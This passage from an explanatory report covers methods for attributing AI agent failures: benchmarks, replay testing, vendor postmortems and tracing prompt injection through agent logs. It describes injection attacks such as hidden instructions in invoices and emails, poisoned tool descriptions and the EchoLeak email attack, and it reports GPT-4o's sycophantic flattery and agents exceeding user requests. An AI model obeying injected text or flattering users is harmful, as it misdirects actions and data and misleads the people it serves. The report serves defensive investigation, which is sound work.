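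Sometimes no single correction would have rescued the run. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents that had to find a missing character in a short program. One agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language's operators at step 8, another passed them on at step 9, and a third invented an answer from them at step 12. According to the paper's analysis, correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped but not been enough, so it names step 12 as the cause because a correction there would reduce the failure most. This extends the definition to failures with several causes, but the estimates of each correction's effect come from language models, not reruns.

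Many failures may have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied 596 failures by agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. They looked for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer complete the task, and found one in only 66 failures (11.1%). The share was about 2% for retail and nearly 40% for airlines. In most of the other failures, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task could still be completed. Decisive steps are probably more common in trust failures, because an agent that exceeds its authority has usually taken some action, but the study did not measure this.

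### Automated attribution

A long run may contain far more steps than a person can check, so researchers have tested whether language models can identify the decisive one. The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and human experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive error in each. The best scores in the paper that introduced the benchmark were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. Other methods from 2025 did better. Liao and colleagues list step scores for one of them, GraphTracer, of 28.0% on hand-built systems and 44.4% on automatically assembled ones.

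Methods from 2026 give the model more structure or more evidence. Liao and colleagues turn the log into a graph that shows which steps used information from earlier ones. A language model traces errors through this graph, picks up to four candidates, and judges, without rerunning anything, which repair would have made the run succeed. Wang and colleagues also use a dependency graph, but they give the model the correct answer to the task. Chen and colleagues collected 220 new failures from three systems and recorded everything each component received as well as what it produced. In one condition, their method also reran the system from up to three candidate steps with a corrected input and observed the next three steps.

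| Work | Failures | Evidence available | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (2025) | 184 | Agents' outputs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, average of six models | The same 184 | Agents' outputs and the correct answer | Not reported | 20.7% on hand-built systems, 44.8% on automatically assembled ones |
| Liao and colleagues | The same 184 | Agents' outputs | 74.1% on hand-built systems, 66.7% on automatically assembled ones | 32.8% on hand-built systems, 50.0% on automatically assembled ones |
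| Chen and colleagues, records only | 220 others | Inputs, outputs, system design and the correct answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, with replay | The same 220 others | As above, plus reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The scores in different rows are not directly comparable. A method that named step 2 in the payment run would be right by the Who&When definition and wrong by the one Chen and colleagues use. The two benchmarks also count steps differently for the same agent system. When Chen and colleagues withheld the correct answer, their score for the step fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. Scoring rules vary too. *DeFA* (2026) also reports how often a method comes within one or three steps of the label, while *CatchBench* (2026) cites an evaluation that requires both the agent and the exact step to be right. Small leads deserve caution even within one table of results. Liao and colleagues beat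 the previous best method by 3.45 points on the hand-built systems, or about two of the 58 runs.

Comparisons within a single study are more reliable than comparisons across studies. Using one method, Chen and colleagues identified the step that caused the failure about 30% of the time from complete records, but only 17% of the time when they removed the inputs and the description of the system. An investigator who has only what the agents said is therefore much less likely to find that step. Even with good records, the best methods pick the wrong step about half the time or more, so a model's answer is better treated as a lead than as a finding.

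High scores can also come from how a benchmark assigns its labels. When an agent gives up, Naagarajan and Streif by convention label the point where it gave up, which is usually near the end. In their tests, always picking the last step without reading the run was correct between 67% and 96% of the time. On failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay, the same rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a method exceeds the best rule of this kind. Some published methods clearly exceed it, but the methods they tested on give-up failures did not.

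Researchers can avoid disputed labels by creating the error themselves. *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark from 2026, contains 12,326 failures, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark's designers kept only the errors that turned success into failure. Each failure therefore has a known cause, although planted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own.

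*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does not use labels. In a simulated back office, a model reads a failed run and chooses one action to replace. The software restores the state just before that action, makes the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times. It also replays the original action five times as a placebo, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

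The best of 13 models scored 51.3 percentage points on 62 failures, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. When Canale and Soulis made a strong model intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, so always choosing the last step would not have worked here. However, models are scored on whether their repair is effective, and a repair may work at a step other than the one where the trouble began.

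### Replay as a causal test

The placebo guards against treating something as the cause of a failed run because it was present, an easy mistake to make when reading transcripts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) give an example in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They examined 24,000 agent runs to see which channels carried the malicious instructions that worked. Of the 9,199 successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% arrived in replies from outside services, but such replies also carried the instructions in 84.6% of the tasks. The high share of successful attacks therefore mostly reflected how the benchmark's designers had distributed the instructions, rather than a special vulnerability to replies from outside services.

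An investigator can test a suspected cause by replaying the run with only that cause changed. Models behave partly at random, so the investigator has to compare how often the failure occurs with and without the change, which takes many runs if the failure is rare. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, the chance of never seeing it in *n* independent replays is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. The investigator therefore needs about 300 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Even if 300 replays after a repair produce no failures, the failure rate could still be close to 1%.

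Comparing two versions takes more runs. Suppose three of 300 unaltered replays fail, and none of 300 replays with a suspicious letter removed does. This is weak evidence that the letter was responsible, because even if it made no difference, all three failures would fall in the unaltered group about one time in eight. The investigator would need about 4,700 replays of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a change had halved a 1% failure rate.

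Starting later in the run can save much of this effort. Suppose the reader agent in the six-step payment run copies the wrong number 2% of the time, and the checker model approves half of the wrong accounts it sees. The whole pipeline then fails in 1% of runs. The investigator can keep the recorded steps up to some point and let the pipeline redo the rest:

| First step redone | Replays that misdirect the payment |
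|---|---|
| Step 1 or 2 | 1% |
| Step 3, 4 or 5 | 50% |
| Step 6 | 100% |

Five replays from step 3 have a 97% chance of reproducing the failure at least once. The table also shows which steps made the failure more likely. The failure rate rises from 1% to 50% when replays keep the copying error from step 2, and to 100% when they also keep the approval from step 5.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) builds a method on this idea. The method redraws the decision at one step many times and reports the change in the failure rate with a confidence interval. The size of the change can mislead. Step 1, opening the invoice, did no harm, but redoing it reduces the failure rate as much as redoing step 2 because the reader agent gets another chance to copy the number correctly. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new decision still measurably reduces the failure rate. In the payment run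 this is step 5, which agrees with the definition based on inevitability. An investigator who used only this rule would miss the copying error, so it helps to look at the whole table.

Shah also divides responsibility between steps that cause a failure together. The method holds different combinations of steps at their recorded values and averages how much each step adds to the probability of failure. In a synthetic example where two bad steps were both necessary, it gave them 0.44 and 0.45 out of a correct total of 0.91, and gave a third step almost nothing. It would give half the responsibility to each of the two forged documents, either of which was sufficient to cause the failure. Shah tested the method only on artificial models with known causes, so its accuracy on real incidents is unknown.

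All of these tests assume that the restored state matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this at 24 points in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, with a fixed script in place of a language model. Copies restored from identical snapshots agreed with one another at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence, and saving it removed every difference.

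Agreement among replays is therefore not enough, and the investigator should first compare an unaltered replay with the original record. Checking only the final results would not have revealed the problem, because they matched in every case.

The investigator also has to decide how much to correct. Suppose the reader agent had already saved the wrong account number in the company's address book. A replay that corrects only the text the agents see would leave the wrong number in the address book, and the payment might still go to the wrong account. To test whether the copying error caused the loss, the investigator has to restart the run from a point before the error or correct the address book as well.

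### The dispute over root causes

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents in complex systems, objects to searching for a single root cause because a chain of events has no natural beginning. The reader agent may have copied the wrong number because the invoice had a new layout, the layout may have changed because the supplier had switched accounting software, and so on. Investigators have to stop somewhere, and they often stop at the nearest operator or broken part. They may then overlook the conditions that made the error dangerous.

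Leveson treats accidents as failures to control the behaviour of a whole system, including its managers and machines. In her method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), the investigator first identifies the loss and maps who controls what and what feedback they receive. For each person or component with some control, the investigator asks what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable given the information it had. The investigator then looks for weaknesses across the system, such as poor communication or gradual changes that nobody reviewed, before making recommendations.

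This approach is especially useful when every component works as specified but none is assigned to check whose account an invoice names. The investigator then has no error to correct, but could still use CAST to ask why the finance team thought the checker model did this. Only 11.1% of failures in one collection had a confirmable decisive step, which also suggests that investigators who look for one will often not find it.

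The usual reply is that an engineer still has to change a particular instruction, permission or piece of code, and a general finding that the company controlled its pipeline poorly does not identify which one. There is evidence that specific changes can work. In the experiments by Canale and Soulis, at least one model found a single-action repair for 57 of the 62 failures. Their selection favoured this result, because they excluded runs in which the agent had run out of steps, reasoning that one action could not repair those. *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that correcting the labelled step rescued all 30 runs in a random sample, but adds that this does not prove the step was the only cause, since correcting another step might have worked too.

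These positions are compatible if the company does not assume that the best place for a repair is where the failure began. CAST also ends in specific recommendations, and Leveson mainly objects to stopping the investigation at the first plausible cause. In the six-step payment run, halving the reader agent's copying errors would reduce the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. An improved checker model that missed only one wrong account in twenty would reduce it to 0.1%, and would also catch most forged invoices, which the reader agent copies correctly. The checker is therefore the better place to start, even though the reader agent made the first mistake. The reader agent also needs repair if other pipelines in the company use it without a checker.

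## Component bugs

An investigator can call a wrong account number a component bug only after comparing it with a specification, such as "copy the payee's account number exactly", and showing that the invoice was ordinary.

A single wrong number violates the specification, but a language model will occasionally miscopy an ordinary invoice even when nobody has changed anything. To tell whether the reader agent has become worse, the company needs a tolerated error rate as well as a specification. If it accepts one wrong number in 1,000 and now gets 20 in 1,000, something has probably changed.

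### Where the bug can be

Some bugs are in the ordinary code that parses the model's output, checks permissions and decides when to retry. For example, companies can set a rule that stops Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing emails labelled confidential. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers noticed in January that it was processing them anyway. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Those folders presumably also exposed incoming messages in the same email threads, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Trust failed here even though the specification was explicit, the inputs were ordinary and the model itself may have worked perfectly.

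Other bugs are in the serving system, which sends each request to a server, formats the text for the model and selects each word of the output from the model's probabilities. OpenAI found one in Codex, its coding agent, that made the model switch languages mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*).

The fault can also be in the trained model. For example, the reader agent might have learned in training to take the first account number on a page, even though nobody wrote that rule into the code.

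### How to look for it

Investigators have several ways to test whether a bug caused a failure, and each predicts a particular result if it did.

| Method | What the investigator does | Result if a bug is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare versions | Runs the same invoices through the old and new versions | Only the new version fails, or it fails more often |
| Roll back | Returns the live service to the old version | Failures stop, and resume if the new version returns |
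| Bisect | Repeatedly tests the middle of the list of changes | Failures begin at one change |
| Run known-good inputs | Runs ordinary invoices with known answers | Some of them fail |
| Compare failure rates | Counts failures by server, version and user group | Failures cluster where the faulty part runs |

The first three methods work only for a bug that a change introduced. If the reader agent has always miscopied a certain layout, the old version will fail too, so known-good inputs are a better test.

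Bisection is the quickest way to find the change responsible for a failure in a long list of changes. Suppose the company made 100 changes between a version that worked and one that fails. The investigator tests the version that includes the first 50. If it fails, the responsible change is among those 50; otherwise, it is among the rest. Each test halves the list, so seven tests are enough.

A rare failure makes each test longer, as it does with replays, and one mistaken "pass" sends the rest of the search in the wrong direction. If the bug makes the reader agent miscopy 2% of invoices, and the agent never miscopied any before, the investigator needs about 245 invoices per test, or roughly 1,700 in all, to keep the risk of a mistaken "pass" below 5% for the whole search.

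Bisection finds the change that made the failure appear, which may not be the change that contains the fault. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes crashes in OpenAI's search infrastructure caused by a bug that had been in a widely used software library for more than 18 years. The crashes began only after engineers made an unrelated routine use more memory. Bisection would have led to that change, and reverting it would probably have stopped the crashes but left the bug in place.

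Known-good inputs are especially useful when several companies run the same model. Moonshot AI lets other companies run its Kimi models, and its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* offers fixed tests to help users tell a defect in the model from a provider's mistake in running it. In one such test, Kimi K2 made 1,286 successful tool calls on Moonshot's own service but only 218 on vLLM, an open-source serving program. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recounts that an engineer then assembled the prompts outside vLLM and sent the finished text to the model. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault was in how vLLM assembled prompts.

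vLLM had left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For security, it passes on only the options that a model's template explicitly declares, and Kimi's template had not declared this one. Each side followed its own rules, and the bug was in the mismatch between them. After this repair and two others, successful calls rose to about 1,000, but more than 300 still failed, some because the model called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's own service prevents such calls by restricting what the model can write. Its perfect score therefore came partly from a safeguard, and an investigator who compares two services in this way is testing more than the model.

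How failures cluster can indicate where the fault is. Clustering by server suggests a fault in the serving system, while clustering by something the model can read, such as a setting in the system prompt, suggests a fault in the model or the prompt.

A clean test result rules out only the faults that the tests could have detected. The Codex team tested every version of its command-line program from 0.40 onwards, along with hardware and prompt changes, and found several small problems but no large one. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch later reported a fault that had first shipped in version 0.43.0 and remained after the investigation. According to Fitch, it gave no obvious error message and appeared only in public releases on computers with certain settings.

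### Three bugs at once

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how overlapping bugs can make these methods less effective. Users began to complain about Claude's answers in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late that month and eventually found three bugs in its serving system.

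| Bug | Symptom | Known extent | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to servers set up for very long inputs, from 5 August | Worse answers | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | New routing logic from 4 September |
| Wrong server configuration, from 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Three models; no share published | Rollback on 2 September |
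| New code for selecting words, from late August, which exposed a compiler bug | The most probable word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Confirmed on Claude Haiku 3.5; no share published | Rollbacks from 4 September |

The routing bug affected users unevenly. About 30% of Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too, so some users had repeated trouble.

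Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers. The change increased the number of misrouted requests, but the routing bug was already more than three weeks old. An investigator who checked only that day's changes would have missed the bug.

Overlapping bugs also make a successful repair look like a failure. When Anthropic rolled back the faulty configuration on 2 September, the routing bug was still active, so an investigator who counted only total complaints could have concluded that the rollback had not worked. Counting each symptom separately avoids this. Bronson's team also faced overlapping problems, an old library bug and crashes from one faulty machine. The engineers assumed a single cause, so the correct explanation for one set of crashes seemed wrong because it didn't fit the other. They made progress when they used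 a script to sort a year of crashes by type and found that one type came from a single region and had a clear starting date.

The investigation also faced obstacles unrelated to overlap. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had masked it until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

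### Could the company have done it on purpose?

Anthropic denied deliberately making Claude worse and said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The bugs make this more credible, because each began with a specific change and a plan to save money would be unlikely to produce stray Thai characters. If Anthropic served worse answers under heavy demand, quality would fall and recover with the daily load, but the postmortem reports no test of this. The denial therefore rests mainly on the company's knowledge of its own decisions, which outsiders cannot check.

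A second Anthropic postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), concerns an agent product and repeats that the company never intentionally degrades its models. Yet one of the three causes it identifies was deliberate. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level from high to medium to shorten long delays, although its own tests showed slightly lower intelligence at medium. The denial can still be true of the model, but a user whose agent wrote worse code had reason to feel misled. Fortune (2026) quoted a user who appreciated the postmortem but still did not fully trust it. Under this report's definition, the lower default was not a component bug, because the software did what its new specification required.

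Another of the three causes was clearly a bug. From 26 March, the software was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead it did so on every later turn, and the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did. A payer agent with the same fault could lose its record of why it had put an invoice on hold. The bug passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside Anthropic, and engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause. The company now wants more staff to use the exact version that customers have.

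### Changes that do harm together

The remaining cause was an instruction to keep replies short, which Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April after weeks of tests had found no problem. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop in performance. According to Anthropic, the instruction was harmful in combination with other prompt changes.

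A change that causes a failure only in combination with another change can pass every test in which it is the only change. An investigator can catch it by adding each change alone to the old version and removing each change alone from the new one. If neither of two changes causes the failure by itself, but removing either one fixes it, they caused it together.

That is much harder with changes to training than with lines in a prompt. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined changes to how feedback, memory and newer data were used, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes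 that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. The rollback is good evidence that something in the update was responsible, but it cannot show which changes were. Testing every combination of three changes would require eight trained models, and OpenAI reports no such experiment. It says only that the changes "may have played a part". Ezell and colleagues cite the case as one where the cause was not obvious even to the developer.

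### Is a learned tendency a bug?

GPT-4o's sycophancy can reasonably be called a bug, because OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and the model flattered people who were using it in ordinary ways. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it "an AI personality bug" on his blog. Calling it a bug also affects how seriously a developer treats the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because its measurements looked good. OpenAI has since promised to let behavioural problems block a release.

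However, the training process made highly rewarded answers more likely, as it was built to do. No line of code was wrong, and the Model Spec doesn't define exactly when agreement becomes flattery. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an even less clear case, where several models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. It contrasts the habit with "model bugs" that can be traced to a specific change. A single mention in an answer was harmless, and nobody had specified how many would be too many.

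The investigation traced the goblins to ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned them about 78 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI then found that the reward for sounding nerdy tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The mentions had also spread to responses without the setting, although training had never rewarded them there.

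It makes more sense to judge a tendency by its specification than by whether anyone can find a faulty line. A reader agent that habitually takes the first account number has a component bug, because two people could check its output against the instruction and agree. Sycophancy is a weaker case and the goblins hardly qualify. Where the specification is vague, an investigator should report a learned tendency and how often it appears. (Whether a model recognised that it was acting against its principal is a separate question.)

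A learned tendency is harder to repair than code. Developers can suppress it within hours by adding an instruction, but the tendency remains in the model. They can restore an earlier model, but they lose the update's improvements. A lasting repair requires changing the rewards or the data, retraining the model and retesting it widely, since retraining may alter other behaviour. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to that model as well.

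The company in the payment example probably cannot retrain the reader agent. It can return to an earlier version if the provider still offers one, and it can add ordinary code that compares each account number with the supplier's confirmed account before the payer agent sees it.

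## Adversarial action by outsiders and users

Code that compares account numbers would catch a forged invoice as easily as a misread one. The company would still need to know which it had caught, because a fraudster who fails can try again another way.

### Who acted and what they controlled

An adversary may be an outsider who places text where the agent will read it, a supplier or intruder who alters a tool or software package, or an authorised user who misuses the agent. Each controls a different part of the pipeline and leaves traces in different places.

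| Who acts | What they control | In the payment pipeline | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Some of the text the agent reads | Emails an invoice with hidden instructions | Inbox, saved context |
| Supplier or intruder | The code or description of a tool | Makes the connector swap account numbers | Installed code, published releases |
| Authorised user | The agent's instructions | Tells the payer agent to pay a friend's company | User's requests, login records |

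*AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of hijacked agent runs, defines the outsider as an attacker who controls the content of something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, but not the user's instruction, the model's weights or the code of the tools. The attacker's text may be a *prompt injection*, which is planted so that the agent treats it as an instruction, or a plain lie, such as a false account number on an invoice.

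An altered tool can be hard to tell from a faulty one. The connector that changed the supplier's account number had an outdated address book, but tampering by an intruder would leave the same mismatch between the transcript and the bank's log. The investigator can compare the installed code with the connector vendor's published release, and the release with the vendor's source code. If the installed copy differs from the release, someone probably changed it on the company's machines or on the way there. If those two match but the release differs from the source, the change probably entered while the vendor was building or publishing the release. If the change is in the source too, the edit history identifies the account that made it, though an intruder may have been using that account.

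In September 2025, Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email, had begun copying every message to an outside address. Its first 15 versions had worked normally. The routes can also overlap. Ezell and colleagues point out that a tool's description, which a model reads to learn how to use the tool, may itself contain a prompt injection.

Pustozerova and colleagues note that an agent can faithfully carry out dangerous instructions from a trusted, authenticated user, and that whether this counts as a security incident depends on which threats the designers set out to cover. An attacker may also use a stolen login, in which case the agent's records will show the account owner's name. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred simple methods, such as phishing and stolen credentials, to sophisticated attacks on models. An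 investigator should therefore check the login records before looking for a more sophisticated attack.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a problem with a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing data.

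Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from both the user and the system's operator, and could not specify which it was using when it opened a file. His remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable token that combines a file's name with permission to use it. A user who cannot write to the billing file has no such token to give the compiler.

Prompt injection fits this pattern well. The fraudster cannot access the company's bank account, but the payer agent can, and the fraudster's text leads the agent to use that access on the fraudster's behalf.

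The confused deputy comparison is imperfect in other ways. Hardy's compiler never mistook a file name for a command, but a language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and may take part of a document for an instruction. Capabilities also help less when the principal wants the agent to act on what outsiders write. A token that allows payments only to confirmed suppliers would stop the fraud, but a token that allows payments to whatever account an invoice names would not. The comparison also fits poorly when a model recognises an instruction as hostile and follows it anyway, because the model isn't really confused.

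A forged invoice with no hidden instructions fits the idea of prompt injection poorly. *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, treats an action as injected when a document is its decisive cause. In ordinary work, the user's instruction is the main cause and documents supply evidence and details. The company asked the agent to pay invoices, so a false account number is only a detail under this distinction. An investigator who looked only for injected instructions would therefore miss the forgery.

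Some misuse by insiders is closer to Hardy's original case, such as when an employee without access to the bank account persuades the payer agent to make a transfer. The employee is using the agent's authority in place of their own. By contrast, an accountant who is already allowed to make payments and has the agent pay a friend is abusing authority they have.

### Presence, cause and source

Investigators need separate evidence that hostile text was present, that it caused the action, and that a particular party placed it. These three findings are easy to confuse.

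| Finding | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text was present | The context or document as the agent received it, including text a person would not see | A harmful action |
| The text caused the action | Replays with and without the passage, with everything else unchanged | The presence of the text, or the model's own account of its sources |
| A particular party placed it | Mail server logs, login records, edit history, ownership of the account that received the money | A name in the document, or a guess about who benefits |

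Agents often read hostile text without obeying it. *DriftNet* (2026), a system for detecting hijacked runs, labels these failed injections separately from the steps that an attack corrupted. The reader agent might have opened an email with hidden instructions, ignored them, and then miscopied an account number from an ordinary invoice. The email would be the most alarming item in the transcript but would have nothing to do with the loss. As *AgentSentry* (2026) notes, the same action may be a legitimate next step in the user's request or the result of outside content, so screening the content is not enough.

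Searching the log for the attacker's words can also miss an attack. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that agents routinely paraphrase, summarise or translate what they read, so the wording may change completely while the harmful intent remains. If the reader agent has summarised an email for the payer agent, the investigator needs both the email and the summary.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, developed a way to find an injected prompt within a document. Their method splits the document into coherent segments, identifies those that contain injected instructions, and then looks for any data the attacker supplied with them. They report accurate results against eight existing attacks and eight designed to evade the method. This helps to establish presence, but a segment can contain an instruction that the model never followed. (Text may also look hostile although nobody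 meant any harm by it.)

### Tracing an output to a passage

Context tracing addresses cause. The investigator divides everything the model read into passages and estimates how much each one contributed to the output. The simplest methods score each passage on its own or remove one passage at a time, and both fail in predictable cases. Suppose two passages are the only ones that matter, and the model produces the harmful output either always or never. The scores are then:

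| Method | Either passage is enough | Both passages are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Use each passage alone | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Remove one passage at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Average over all combinations | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

The average in the last row is the *Shapley value*, a game-theory method for sharing credit. It works like Shah's method of dividing responsibility between steps, but divides it between passages instead. It finds both passages in both cases, but the number of combinations doubles with every passage added, so in practice researchers test only a sample of the combinations.

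*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by scoring groups of passages. It keeps the groups that contribute most to the output, divides each in half and repeats until each remaining group is a single passage. The paper proves that this method finds every responsible passage if the output requires all of them or if any one is enough. The proof assumes that the Shapley values are exact and that the investigator asks for at least as many passages as there are to find.

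*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that indicate how strongly each piece of input influences each piece of output. It averages only the five highest weights in each passage because most of the others are noise. Passages that lead to the same output share the model's attention, which makes each look less important. The method therefore repeats the calculation on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the passages.

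Both teams planted hostile text themselves, so they knew which passages were hostile. In one test, they inserted an instruction five times at random in documents averaging about 11,000 words and divided them into 100-word passages. In another, they added five false texts per question to a database of 5.2 million texts, from which the system retrieved 50. Each method had to select five passages, and precision is the share of those five that were hostile.

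| Method | Hidden instructions: precision | Seconds | False information: precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| Use each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| Sampled Shapley value | 0.68 | 456 | 0.75 | 146 |
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 2 | 0.68 | 1 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |

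Removing one passage at a time did badly because any one of the planted texts was usually enough for the attack to succeed. For the same reason, testing each passage alone nearly matched TracLLM in the first test with a hundredth of the computation. That advantage depends on the attack. When the researchers planted pairs of texts that worked only together, TracLLM and AttnTrace still found at least 91% of the hostile passages. Asking the model for its sources has another weakness, because an attacker can inject an instruction to cite something else.

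These methods rank passages by influence, not hostility. A method that always returns five passages will do so even when the context contains no attack, and a genuine invoice should strongly influence a payment. Someone still has to read the passages and test the likely attacks by removing them.

The company in the payment example probably cannot see its model's attention weights. AttnTrace avoids this problem by using a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a stand-in. For outputs from GPT-5, removing the five passages identified using the stand-in reduced an attack's success rate from 60% to zero. This is good evidence that the cause was among those five. An investigator would have to restore them in different combinations and rerun the original model to find out which ones mattered.

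### Following an attack through an agent's log

An agent's harmful action may result from text it read many steps earlier. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works backwards from a suspicious tool call. It finds the user request that came before the call, then uses the agent's written reasoning to connect each call to the document or result that prompted it. It compares each call's action, target, and conditions, such as the amount, with the request, and traces calls that exceeded the request back to their origin. If the origin is outside content, the method attributes the action to prompt injection. Otherwise, it leaves open the possibility that the agent misunderstood or made an error.

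The researchers mixed logs of successful attacks with five months of ordinary records containing 1,800 requests and 9,000 tool calls. The method found the exact log line where hostile text had entered in about 94% of 600 attacks. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it also scored 94%, against 76% for the best rival and 70% for the coding agent Codex working directly from the logs. The researchers reported time and token use in relative terms. When a model analysed the complete history without narrowing it first, it took 31% more time and used 51% more tokens (the units of text that models process).

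When Yao and colleagues linked the calls in time order and ignored the reasoning, accuracy fell from 91% to 74% on another set of 100 attacks. That loss matters when a provider supplies only a summary of the model's reasoning. Every incident in these tests was a real injection. In ordinary runs, the method wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%) as outside the user's request, but the researchers did not continue the trace from those steps. The results therefore do not show how often the method would attribute an agent's own mistake to an outsider.

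Developers also need to know which line of code let the text in. In the case of the poisoned knowledge-base file, filtering by the log still left 1,518 function calls to inspect. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* presents a tool called Origin, which groups such calls by the kind of source they read from, such as the web or a knowledge base. In each of eight incidents across five applications, an analyst using Origin narrowed the candidates to the one correct call. Origin covers only applications whose code fixes the order of the steps, which excludes agents like OpenClaw.

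Text stored in an agent's memory can cause harm in a later run. *MemAudit* (2026) proposes tracing a harmful output to the stored entries that influenced it. The investigator then has to find the earlier run in which the agent wrote the entry and identify what it was reading at the time. Yao and colleagues tested their method on 45 attacks that crossed sessions and found the entry point in more than 85% of them, but they consider the sample too small for a general conclusion.

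### EchoLeak as an investigation problem

EchoLeak is a vulnerability that let an email make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs, the research group that found it, contacted Microsoft in January 2025, that Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and that Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* reports that the attack needed only one email from someone without a login and got past several of Microsoft's defences.

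The weakness is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. Its record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) includes two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both organizations rate the possible loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft gives a higher score because it also assumes that the harm could extend beyond the vulnerable component's security boundary and include some alteration of data.

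| Question | Public record | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Could an outsider's email make Copilot disclose data? | Yes, the researchers demonstrated it and Microsoft repaired it | None needed |
| Did anyone else use the weakness before the repair? | Microsoft denies that attackers obtained sensitive data | Stored emails, a log of which emails entered Copilot's context, and a log of outgoing requests |
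| Did the model recognise the commands as hostile? | Open | Reasoning traces and tests of the unrepaired version |
| If there was a real attack, who carried it out? | No attacker identified | Mail server records and ownership of the address that received the data |
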